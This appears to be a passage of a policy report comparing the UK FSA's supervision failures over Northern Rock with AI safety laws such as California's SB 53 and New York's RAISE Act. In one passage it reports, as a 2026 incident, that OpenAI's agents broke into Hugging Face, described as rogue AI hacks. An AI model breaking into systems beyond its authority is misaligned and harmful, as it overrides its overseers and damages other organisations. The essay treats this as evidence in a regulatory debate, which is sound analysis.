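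Turner called the common description of the FSA's approach as "light touch" a caricature. He said the FSA had always had clear rules and had often used its powers to make firms improve. But he accepted that it had divided its attention to banks badly. Its specialists had spent much of their time on Basel II, an international standard for bank capital, and too little on liquidity, which is a bank's ability to find cash when its debts fall due. A bank with plenty of capital to absorb losses when borrowers default can still run out of cash.

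### Northern Rock

Northern Rock began as a building society, a lender that traditionally finances mortgages from its members' savings. By 2007 it was a bank and the UK's fifth largest mortgage lender, according to the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Its lending had far outgrown its savers' deposits, and it borrowed the difference in the wholesale markets, where financial institutions lend in large amounts. At the end of 2006, about 40 percent of its funding came from securities backed by its mortgages, 24 percent from wholesale borrowing, and 6 percent from covered bonds, which are also secured on mortgages.

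Northern Rock had to keep finding new lenders because households repaid their mortgages over about 25 years, while much of the money that financed those mortgages fell due far sooner. A simplified bank might finance £100 million of mortgages with £30 million of deposits and £70 million from investors. If £10 million of the investors' money falls due this month and nobody will renew it, the bank must find £10 million in cash. It cannot demand early repayment from its borrowers, and when investors are frightened it may be unable to sell the mortgages at a reasonable price, so it can fail even if every household is paying on time.

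Northern Rock's difficulties became severe in August 2007, when investors worried about losses on American mortgages stopped buying this kind of debt. Until then, the FSA had paid very little attention to the bank. In October, the FSA asked its internal auditors to examine its supervision of the bank since January 2005 and compare it with its supervision of other firms. They reported in March 2008.

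An FSA department that mainly dealt with insurance groups supervised Northern Rock until June 2006. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurer, and it was not supervised alongside other banks until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn, and none met its senior management during the period of the audit, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

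The panel considered Northern Rock in February 2006. It concluded that the bank needed only the lightest regime and lengthened the interval between full reviews from two years to three, so the next was due in about February 2009. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reported that the supervisory team had proposed two years. The auditors could not fully reconstruct how the team had reached its assessment, because it had kept no formal records of key meetings. The team had sent the panel every document the FSA's procedures required, but the procedures did not require any developed financial analysis, so the panel had none comparing Northern Rock's growth targets, narrow margins and dependence on wholesale funding with those of similar banks. The panel marked out only a few matters for close supervision, including the coming retirement of the bank's finance director.

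The FSA held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, according to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008). There were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of those seven, five took place on a single day and two were by telephone, so it seems that the FSA's supervisors met the bank in person on only one day in 2007 before the crisis began. Moore gives an average of 43 meetings for the five largest retail banks, apparently in the same part of 2007. Those banks were bigger and more complicated, which explains some of the gap but surely not all of it. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme.

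It is not quite clear why the FSA supervised the bank so lightly. Black writes that the FSA ranked it as having relatively low impact, which would help explain the neglect. The audit, however, treated it as a high-impact firm. If the audit is right, the panel probably thought the bank's failure would do great harm but was unlikely.

#### The run

On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for and received emergency support from the Bank of England. According to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, officials settled the terms overnight and announced them at 7 am the next day. Long queues formed outside the bank's branches that day, and its website later collapsed. This was Britain's first bank run since Victorian times. Depositors withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). Small savers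 had good reason to queue, because the compensation scheme of the time would not have covered all their money if a bank closed.

The Treasury announced on Monday 17 September that it would guarantee Northern Rock's deposits. It later extended the guarantee to some of the bank's wholesale funding, and it eventually covered up to £51 billion of liabilities. The search for a private buyer failed, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

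The cross-party committee of MPs published its unanimous report in January 2008. It called Northern Rock's directors "the principal authors" of the bank's difficulties, because they had pursued a reckless business model that relied too heavily on wholesale funding. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that the bank did not endanger the financial system. According to *FSA blasted over Northern Rock "failure"*, the FSA had admitted that there were clear warning signs before the crisis, and the MPs concluded that it had failed to make the bank's board act on them. The MPs found fault with the rules too, describing the UK's liquidity regime for banks as flawed. They also criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA together for preparing the rescue badly and not planning how to announce a guarantee.

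#### The internal audit

The FSA published a summary of the audit on 26 March 2008. Its statement, which Mondo Visione reproduced, listed four failings in the supervision of Northern Rock. The supervisory team had not engaged enough with the bank and, in particular, had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of the business model as market conditions changed. The team's managers had not properly checked the quality and rigour of its work. Too few people had supervised the bank directly. The FSA had also not done enough to make sure the team used all the available information about risk.

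The auditors considered Northern Rock an extreme case among the firms they reviewed and said it was not typical of how the FSA supervised high-impact firms. Rosemary Hilary, the director of internal audit, supported the FSA's risk-based framework and said the problem lay mainly in how the FSA had applied it.

The FSA's board added that even acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The board had an obvious interest in saying so, and Moore read the remark as a possible dig at the Treasury and the Bank of England. The claim is still plausible, because supervisors would have had to persuade or force Northern Rock to change its funding well before August 2007 to protect it from the events of that month. A team that followed the FSA's procedures perfectly would have met the bank far more often, but it might still have thought the business model was for the directors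 to choose.

### From reaffirmation to reversal

The FSA at first defended its approach. A month after the run, its chief executive, Hector Sants, rejected calls to reconsider principles-based regulation and argued that the market turmoil underlined its benefits (Hamilton, 2007, *FSA CEO Says Rules Will Have a Place in Principles-Based Regulation*). He said that principles obliged managers to keep asking whether they were controlling their risks, in both calm and turbulent markets.

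The board also treated Northern Rock as a failure to carry out a sound policy when it responded to the audit in March 2008. It confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" and repeated that firms' boards and managers were primarily responsible for keeping their firms sound. Its remedy was a "supervisory enhancement programme", under which the FSA would set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm, send specialists to check regularly that teams were following procedures, train its staff better, involve its senior managers more and pay more attention to liquidity.

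That position became much harder to hold in October 2008, when the government had to put public money into Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. These banks were far larger than Northern Rock and presumably received much more of the FSA's attention, so the kind of neglect the auditors had found could hardly be the whole explanation.

Turner, who became chairman in September 2008, told the Treasury Committee in February 2009 that the FSA had worked under a philosophy of regulation "which I think in retrospect was wrong" (Corporate Law and Governance blog, 2009). He said that the FSA had not seen it as part of its role to question a bank's strategy, and that politicians had pressed it to be less intrusive.

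Sants completed the reversal in a speech on 12 March 2009. He said he still believed that most people in the markets were decent, but that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". He also said that the phrase "principles-based" had been misunderstood. The FSA could not have operated on principles alone, because European law required detailed rules and some areas, such as bank capital, needed them. The law firm Katten published long extracts from the speech.

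Sants said the FSA would now practise "intensive supervision". Officials would "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" and intervene if they thought a decision would endanger the FSA's objectives. This meant acting on their own view of the future as well as on observable facts, which had previously been their only basis for action. Sants also promised "credible deterrence", under which the FSA would use all its powers, including criminal prosecution, and he said that people should be "very frightened" of it. He conceded that officials would sometimes be wrong and that too much intervention would stifle innovation, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*. He also insisted that the FSA had adapted its old approach, not "jettisoned" it.

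*The Turner Review* followed within days. Turner agreed with the auditors that the FSA had fallen short of professional standards over Northern Rock. He added that even where supervisors had met the FSA's standards, they had not been aggressive enough in demanding changes to excessively risky business models.

He also described a gap between institutions. The FSA supervised firms one at a time, while the Bank of England studied the financial system but concentrated on inflation. Neither took responsibility for acting on dangers that had built up across many banks, so several banks could follow the same risky strategy without any official having to add up the risks.

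Turner doubted that more inspectors alone would solve the problem. A single American regulator had more than 30 staff on site at any time at a bank the size of Citibank. Even after the planned expansion, a major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors, none permanently on site. Yet the American system had been no better at preventing bank failures. Canada, whose methods were closer to Britain's, had so far suffered less from the crisis, and so had Spain, which supervised its banks intensively. Four countries are too few to show what works, but they offer little evidence that the amount of supervision was decisive.

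### What intensive supervision changed

The FSA set out to hire 280 more supervisors and specialists by the end of 2009, which would increase its supervisory capacity by 30 percent. It cut the maximum time between full reviews of high-impact firms from three years to two. Supervisors were to examine whether a bank's strategy was sustainable, compare the bank with similar ones, and demand more capital or liquidity if the strategy was too risky. They would also look at how the bank paid its staff and question managers and auditors about how it valued its assets.

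The FSA also reorganised itself. Black reports that before the crisis it devoted roughly 60 percent of its resources to regulating how firms behaved towards customers and markets and 40 percent to their financial soundness, and that it reversed those proportions afterwards. It moved its Risk Division from a marginal role to a central one. The division now approved every supervisory plan, and one of its members had to be present at important internal meetings about a bank. These rules were a response to a clear failure at Northern Rock, where the FSA as a whole had assumed that its staff were monitoring the bank much more closely than they were.

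The FSA had always had to approve people for certain influential posts, but it had treated this largely as paperwork. It now began to interview candidates about their competence. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 applicants. Black had heard that the FSA also turned some candidates away before the interview stage, so these figures may understate how many it turned down.

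Fines also rose by 53 percent in 2009/10, though Black does not specify whether this refers to the total or the average, and fines had already been rising before then. Under a policy announced in March 2010, the FSA could base a firm's fine on up to 20 percent of its revenue from the line of business in which the breach occurred. It could base an individual's fine on up to 40 percent of their salary and benefits from the job concerned, with a minimum starting point of £100,000 in serious cases of market abuse. The EU's AI Act also links penalties to the size of the business, but SB 53 does not.

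These figures measure how active the FSA became, not whether banks became safer. Close supervision was also not entirely new to the FSA, which had already examined retail firms intensively under a programme called Treating Customers Fairly.

The FSA changed its rulebook much less than its supervision. It kept all eleven Principles and still preferred to state its expectations in general terms where European law allowed. Managers and directors remained primarily responsible for their firms, but the FSA no longer relied on their assurances that they were meeting that responsibility. It now called itself "outcomes-focused" instead of "principles-based", though the title of its 2007 paper had already included the word "outcomes".

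Despite the new regime, the coalition government proposed in 2010 to move the supervision of banks' financial soundness from the FSA to the Bank of England and to create a separate agency for consumer protection and markets. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2012, and the FSA ceased to exist in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over the supervision of banks' soundness, and the new Financial Conduct Authority kept the eleven Principles in its handbook.

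## The case that these laws will fail as the Financial Services Authority did

The pessimistic case joins objections that American critics have raised against SB 53 to the history of the FSA. It runs as follows:

1. The law lets each developer choose how safe its models have to be.
2. The developer knows far more than the state about its models and safeguards, so officials cannot easily tell whether it has chosen well.
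3. Competition rewards a developer that chooses a lower level of safety, because tests and safeguards cost time and money.
4. Officials check what developers write, and act only after a visible breach or an actual harm.
5. Nothing else, such as customers, investors or bad publicity, keeps the level up.
6. Therefore developers will comply on paper while the risk from their models rises, as happened in British banking before 2007.

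The conclusion depends on the premise about customers, investors and publicity, because a developer might keep high standards to protect its reputation even if no official read its framework. The FSA made a similar assumption when it expected markets to discipline banks. The argument does not require any developer to weaken its safeguards. If a developer keeps the same safeguards while its models become more capable, it can follow its framework exactly and still expose the public to more risk each year.

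British banking fits the argument fairly well, since the FSA left the business model to a bank's directors and mainly checked committees and procedures. California's officials look weaker still, because SB 53 gives them far fewer powers than the FSA had. The California Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch", which is close to the description of the FSA that Turner rejected as a caricature.

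### What the critics of SB 53 argue

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued much of this case in November 2025 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI considers SB 53 a good first step for a state but objects to copying it nationally. Its main complaint is that the law sets no minimum standard. A large company could write in its framework, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and could drop any commitment by publishing a new policy. A company that discovered a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

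ARI's example of a company that does nothing is a little too strong, because a document that commits a company to nothing would hardly meet the statute's definition of a framework. ARI's argument is stronger for a company that does something, but too little.

Two analyses hosted by Stanford Law School reach a similar verdict. One of them, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, scores SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. It rates the law "partial" on three principles, including transparency and security, and "vague" on five, including safety, accountability and governance. It finds nothing in the law on the other two, data stewardship and explainability. It concludes that SB 53 provides merely "disclosure of intentions", partly because the law does not ban the release of dangerous models, require independent audits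 or create a dedicated regulator.

These scores measure how far the law falls short of one checklist, which includes matters that have little to do with catastrophe, such as intellectual property in training data. The individual gaps are therefore stronger evidence than a low total. The companion essay, Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, identifies the central gap, which is that a developer has to describe what it does but does not have to prove that it works. The essay also points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008. That is weak evidence against disclosure in particular, because close supervision did not prevent the crash either, and either measure may still have made it smaller.

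Critics and supporters of SB 53 largely agree that developers know more than officials. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, says the law leaves risk management to the companies because they hold much of the technical expertise. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Critics argue that a company that knows more than its regulator can also mislead it, or be wrong without anyone noticing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, gives an example of each. Meta repeatedly assured regulators that it protected its users' privacy, yet failed to prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected 87 million people. OpenAI's adversarial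 testing of GPT-4 missed many capabilities that emerged after the model's release. The article concludes that self-assessment needs strict enforcement by officials with real expertise.

The critics' evidence on competition is thinner. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* argues that developers come under pressure to skip safety steps when a rival does so and reaches the market first. It adds that companies have already broken voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety. This mechanism is plausible, but it supports the case for minimum standards, which were in the version of New York's law that the article defended and are not in the amended RAISE Act. A publish-and-follow law stops developers from secretly skipping steps they have promised to take, but does little to stop them from competing by promising less.

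The remaining complaint is that officials may not find out about breaches. ARI notes that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects the Attorney General to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. It thinks the state will probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's essay adds that the Attorney General must weigh AI against hundreds of other priorities, from antitrust to civil rights. The statute gives officials no power to inspect a developer or test its models, so ARI's account is more accurate than the one from Ziosi and colleagues, who say the law trusts developers and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. But they also think California must build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

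This complaint gained force in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill.

The United States has also long been late to regulate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) recounts. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crashed, and reformed the Federal Reserve's oversight of banks in 1935, two years after a banking crisis. Legislators could still repair the law after those disasters, but critics of SB 53 fear that the first AI disaster could be too large for them to do so again.

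### What they want instead

ARI wants a federal law with independent audits and an agency that can set binding standards, starting from the best practices that companies already follow. The agency could also change which developers and incidents the law covers, and it would have emergency powers for a catastrophe that is imminent or under way. ARI cited New York's original RAISE Act as a model because it required reasonable safeguards as well as barring unreasonably risky releases, but the amended Act has no such minimum. A federal bill described by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, would do part of what ARI wants. It would combine published frameworks and incident reports with regular audits, in which independent companies would evaluate whether a developer's efforts to reduce risk were adequate, a task that SB 53 assigns to no one.

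Some critics writing in the second half of 2026 want much more. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, proposes compulsory testing, "truly independent supervision" and the break-up of the largest AI companies. In *Slippery slop*, she cites banks, medicines and nuclear power as dangerous industries that the United States has managed to regulate. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency that would require safety testing and deal with competition and data protection. They contrast this with a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also argues against leaving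 safety to the industry and for decisions that serve the public interest.

Khan mainly criticizes industry self-regulation without a statute, so her objections apply only partly to SB 53, which lets the state sue.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen its law, by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another company's security. This would fill a gap that OpenAI's own agents had exposed, but it would not let an official reject a developer's danger threshold. The Los Angeles Times commentary warns that AI companies favour regulation as long as they have designed it.

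### The fear of arbitrary enforcement

Other critics have the opposite worry, that a developer cannot know what a vague duty requires until an official or a judge decides, perhaps after an accident, that the developer fell short. Black reports that lawyers made the same complaint about principles-based financial regulation, saying that it lacked certainty and let regulators act retrospectively. She also describes a paradox that the law professor Steven Schwarcz identified. Principles should leave firms free to innovate, but firms that do not know what the enforcer will accept may become more conservative.

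The original RAISE Act provoked this fear because it prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Suppose that Northgate tests a model carefully, judges the remaining risk to be small and releases it, and a year later somebody uses the model in a fatal attack. A court would have to decide whether the risk had been unreasonable at the time of release, and the judge would find it hard to disregard the attack. Kevin Frazier, writing in Lawfare, objected that officials with limited technical knowledge would enforce such vague standards, and that 50 states might interpret them in 50 ways. The AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and research institutions, called the standard subjective, and unworkable for developers who release their models openly, because they cannot foresee or prevent every misuse. Project DisCo, a technology industry policy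 site, complained that the Act put every duty on the original developer and none on those who modify or use its models.

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a test of reasonableness. The reason is that an audit of whether a developer complies with its own protocols cannot show that those protocols are adequate. The reasonableness test was meant to catch a developer that had faithfully followed a weak protocol. The objection about hindsight is harder to answer, because courts do not yet have as much experience with AI developers as they have with drivers and doctors.

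In a reply to Frazier, LawAI complained that some writers accept the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk but oppose every bill that contains them. That may be fair, but it does not show that the RAISE Act was worded clearly enough.

New York's amendments removed the clause that caused most of the alarm, and SB 53 never had one like it, but some vague terms remain. While SB 53 was still a bill, Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argued that phrases such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" would make it too easy for an employee facing dismissal to claim whistleblower protection and obtain a court order blocking the dismissal for months. A developer must also guess what a court will consider a "materially" misleading statement. But California officials must persuade a court before a developer can be fined for breaking its framework. This gives developers better protection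 against arbitrary decisions than banks had under the FSA, which could impose penalties itself, subject to appeal.

In a publish-and-follow law, fear of enforcement can also affect what developers write. The Attorney General can enforce Northgate's 200-hour commitment much more easily than its rival's vague clause, so a careful company that distrusts him has a reason to test thoroughly but promise little. Its models might be as safe as before, but the public would learn less from its framework, which would not bind the company if its managers later became less careful. Both camps of critics therefore have reason to expect empty frameworks, though they disagree about the remedy. Giving officials the power to judge whether a framework is adequate would answer ARI's objection but strengthen Frazier's.

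Both fears could prove correct within a single regime. Black observed that principles can produce their benefits in one part of a regime and their drawbacks in another. Different parts may also have different drawbacks. California, for example, could be too lenient about danger thresholds and unpredictable about misleading statements.

### How far AI developers resemble banks

AI developers resemble banks most in their relationship with regulators, though the comparison is loose in several other respects. Both assess their own risks, know more than their regulators and profit from taking more risk, while outsiders bear much of the loss if they are wrong. In either industry, a regulator can easily mistake a well-organised company for a safe one.

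The FSA neglected Northern Rock partly because it had to divide its attention among all kinds of financial firms. SB 53's full duties apply to only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A small expert team could follow all of them closely, so regulators need not neglect any. But with so few companies, officials have little basis for comparison when a company's decision looks doubtful, and each company has ample money for lawyers and lobbyists.

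Banks and AI developers both have an incentive to take too much risk, but for different reasons. Deposit insurance gives savers less reason to worry about how their bank invests, though it also gives the state a financial reason to supervise the bank. AI developers have no equivalent guarantee, but a company can lose no more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, at least $800 billion of the loss would fall on others, and the developer has little financial reason to take that part into account. The people a model might harm also have no deposits to withdraw, so nothing like the queues outside Northern Rock would force a weak developer to stop.

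Banking supervisors also have better measurements. If a bank has £5 of its own capital for every £100 of loans, it can lose 5 percent of the loans before it becomes insolvent, and an official can compare that figure with losses in past recessions. There is no agreed measure of how close a model is to enabling a catastrophe. This strengthens the pessimists' case, since an official who thinks a developer's threshold is too high has little evidence to prove it, but it also makes their prediction hard to test. Northern Rock's weakness became obvious within weeks once markets froze, whereas the risk from AI could rise for years without causing a disaster or showing up in any agreed measurement.

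California has no counterpart to the FSA, because no agency there has the continuing task of examining developers and challenging their decisions. The danger there is that nobody will supervise developers. New York's DIGIT and the EU's AI Office come closer to the FSA, so its history bears most directly on New York and the EU, where officials could supervise developers badly.

The pessimists are right that the California and New York laws let developers choose their own level of safety, though the EU's law lets the Commission overrule them. Few people dispute that developers know more than officials. Evidence is needed on whether competition leads developers to promise less in their frameworks, whether officials can and will check developers' practices as well as their documents before anyone is hurt, and whether publicity holds developers to a higher standard than the law does. Evidence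 is also needed on whether the FSA failed because it relied on principles or because it supervised banks badly.

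## The case that they can work if the enforcer is capable

Schuett and colleagues make a detailed case for starting with broad principles. They accept the pessimists' premises about developers' incentives, market pressure and officials' limited knowledge, and so they reject self-regulation. Their case depends on somebody competent closely watching how developers apply the principles.

### How specific a requirement should be

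Schuett and colleagues place each requirement separately on a scale from abstract to specific. For model testing, the most abstract version would require developers to use adequate methods to test what their systems can do. A version nearer the middle would mention evaluations and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), name the types of capability to look for, call for independent testers and say that developers should use the results when deciding whether to release the model. The most specific version would prescribe the whole testing regime.

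The detail can come from legislation, an agency's regulations or voluntary standards, each normally more specific than the one before. Under a rule-based approach, the statute is fairly general and the regulations and standards are exact, whereas under a principle-based approach even the standards are rather loose. A publish-and-follow law adds another level, the developer's own framework, which can be more exact than any standard and which the state can enforce.

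Four questions set the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do the firms' incentives match the aim of the requirement?

Schuett and colleagues say that when firms' incentives do not match a principle's aim, it will often be better to prescribe conduct or to oversee closely how firms apply the principle. Close oversight therefore makes a loose requirement tolerable when firms have reason to exploit it.

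Who should supply the detail depends on a second set of questions: which body has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's incentives fit the aim, and whether the body above it can supervise its work.

#### Two practices worked through

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. One is the "responsible capability scaling policy", essentially a safety framework that also commits the company to pausing if it cannot apply the safeguards the policy requires.

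Schuett and colleagues argue that a requirement to have a safety policy should stay abstract, because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, attempts to set thresholds are new, and experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which capabilities. They also argue that legislators, regulators and standards bodies are not well placed to fill in the detail. Companies have most of the expertise and hold private information about their models, and the requirement may need updating faster than public bodies can manage. They conclude that regulators should at first concentrate on overseeing the policies that companies write, though legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which included setting thresholds for intolerable risk.

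The answer to the same questions is different for the duty to report information about models. It is fairly clear what a government needs to know, and many companies already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model. Companies also have a strong reason to withhold information to protect their intellectual property. All of this favours a specific requirement, which regulators can write themselves because they collect information routinely and are less open to industry influence than standards bodies.

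| Safety practice | Recommended specificity for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policy | Abstract | Thresholds and safeguards are unsettled |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract | The science of testing is immature |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | The useful categories of information are clear |
| Security, including of model weights | Middle of the scale | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are new |
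| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Good practice exists only for software |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on risks | Abstract | Experts disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
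| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | The dangers in a dataset are not well understood |

These placements are judgments, and Schuett and colleagues say they are substantially uncertain about many of them. They also date from 2024, so some of the practices may now be ready for firmer rules.

### Why not write the rules now

The simplest reason to wait is that methods change faster than legislation. For several years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests mainly by having people rate the models' answers. By mid-2024, Schuett and colleagues could cite research suggesting that intervening directly on a model's internal representation of harmful behaviour may work better. A law requiring the older technique would have given companies little reason to develop the newer one.

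Thresholds can go out of date just as quickly. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models according to the computing power used to train them. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more computing power on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that the smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have escaped the bill, although it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both.

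An early rule could also make a poor test compulsory. Suppose a statute had required developers to ask a model 100 questions about pathogens in an ordinary chat, and to treat a low score as evidence of safety. The same model might do far better with a search tool, some extra training or better instructions. Drawing out abilities in these ways is called elicitation, and it makes a large difference to test results. A developer could pass the test, release the model and then find that users could do more with it than the test had suggested.

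Finally, regulators can draw on developers' frameworks when they write later rules. Schuett and colleagues expect the law to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, has two outside teams test each model for 200 hours, while one rival allows 50 hours and another 400. After several years, officials might find that teams with 50 hours regularly missed faults that users later discovered, and that teams with 400 hours found little more than Northgate's did. They could then require every developer to allow 200 hours, based on evidence that wasn't available when the laws passed.

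This will not happen automatically. If all three companies had chosen 50 hours, a regulator who copied common practice would have made a bad practice law. Officials need to know what the tests missed as well as what companies promised in their frameworks, and somebody needs the power to write the rule. The EU's Code is perhaps an early example of this process, since companies were already using capability thresholds in their own policies in 2023, and the Code requires signatories to define tiers of capability.

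Regulators can also start with detailed rules, as American nuclear regulators did before moving towards principles from the 1990s. But nuclear technology came from the military, so those regulators initially knew more than the industry did, which is not true of AI regulators.

### Regulating the company instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer another argument for company-wide frameworks, though they do not endorse any particular set of duties. They argue that the law should apply to large developers as organisations because some serious risks are not tied to any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such theft or sabotage.

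Combining models can also create risks. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Both might pass separate tests yet could be dangerous together. A framework that covers the whole company can specify who may connect them and who must check the combination first.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later. This difference supports licensing medicines one at a time but supervising banks as firms.

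A company-wide duty also avoids some disputes about definitions. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so it is hard to say when a model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and separately on major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially. SB 53 follows this approach only in part, because it requires a transparency report for each "new or substantially modified" model, which again raises the question of what counts as new. The law also requires frameworks to deal with the theft of model weights but does not mention the theft of training methods.

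Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover companies based on their spending, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They accept that a law might combine this with a training threshold as an intermediate step. California's SB 53 also combines a training threshold with a financial one, but it uses revenue instead of spending. A start-up that spent $2 billion on research and had no revenue would meet their spending test, but California would not require it to write a framework.

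The main weakness of their approach is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers.

### What the enforcer would have to do

Schuett and colleagues attach demanding conditions to their advice. The principle must concern safety, for example a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators must be able to get the relevant information, probably through both reporting duties and powers to investigate, and to correct practices that violate the principle. Before release, developers might have to submit a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent outsiders should test models and check whether companies have followed their own policies.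 Governments should urgently build the expertise to eventually make these assessments themselves.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that it is much easier to assess a developer's precautions than to specify them. This is often true. An official who doesn't know how many hours of testing are enough can still see that neither of Northgate's outside teams included a biologist, and reject the test for that reason.

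The claim is weaker when the test looks competent. If both teams included good biologists and neither obtained the instructions for making a pathogen, the official has to know whether better elicitation would have succeeded. Schuett and colleagues themselves say that a developer's own staff are uniquely well placed to elicit what its models can do. The official would then depend on Northgate for the knowledge needed to judge Northgate's test. Outside specialists could reduce this dependence if they had enough access to the model, but they would still know less about it than the people who built it.

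### If the principles arrive without the oversight

A legislature can pass a principle years before it has built an expert agency to enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, recommended a principles-based bill that would leave technical details to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities". But it reported disagreement about whether Britain should soon create a regulator for frontier AI or leave this to a later bill, perhaps with ministers holding interim powers.

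The paper also proposed keeping the AI Safety Institute, the government's technical body for testing models, out of regulation so that companies would continue to trust it. The government had allocated £400 million to the institute until the end of the decade and £10 million to start building existing regulators' capabilities. There are good reasons for this arrangement, but it puts most of the expertise in a body that cannot order a company to change anything.

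If Schuett and colleagues' assumptions hold, principles without oversight would be little better than the self-regulation they reject, because companies would interpret a loose duty under the same market pressure and nobody would correct them. They say a more rule-heavy approach may be preferable if any of their assumptions fails, including the assumption that regulators can assess company practices better than they can write detailed rules. The rules they mention include approved training methods, a list of forbidden capabilities and a limit on the computing power used for training.

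That answer is only partly convincing, because a state that lacks the expertise to judge a safety case will probably write bad technical rules too. Even a limit on computing power is harder to apply than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Schuett and colleagues also don't say how long a government should wait for oversight to be in place before changing course.

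A better fallback would be to adopt the rules that require the least technical judgment from officials. A legislature could require an independent audit, specify what a report must contain or guarantee outside testers access to a model. These rules would supply some of the missing oversight, though they would not tell a developer which danger threshold to choose. They also fit Schuett and colleagues' view that some requirements are ready for rules before others.

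California has followed their advice about specificity quite closely, since SB 53 is exact about when developers must report incidents and loose about thresholds and tests. It has not met their other conditions. Even if the state hired 50 excellent inspectors, they would have no power to enter a developer's offices and no standard for rejecting a weak framework. California also has no agency that can gradually turn good practice into binding safety rules, so each such step would need a new statute.

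New York comes closer, because DIGIT is to review frameworks and can make rules about reporting, one of the areas Schuett and colleagues consider ready for specific rules. But DIGIT has no general safety duty to enforce and cannot order a developer to correct an inadequate practice.

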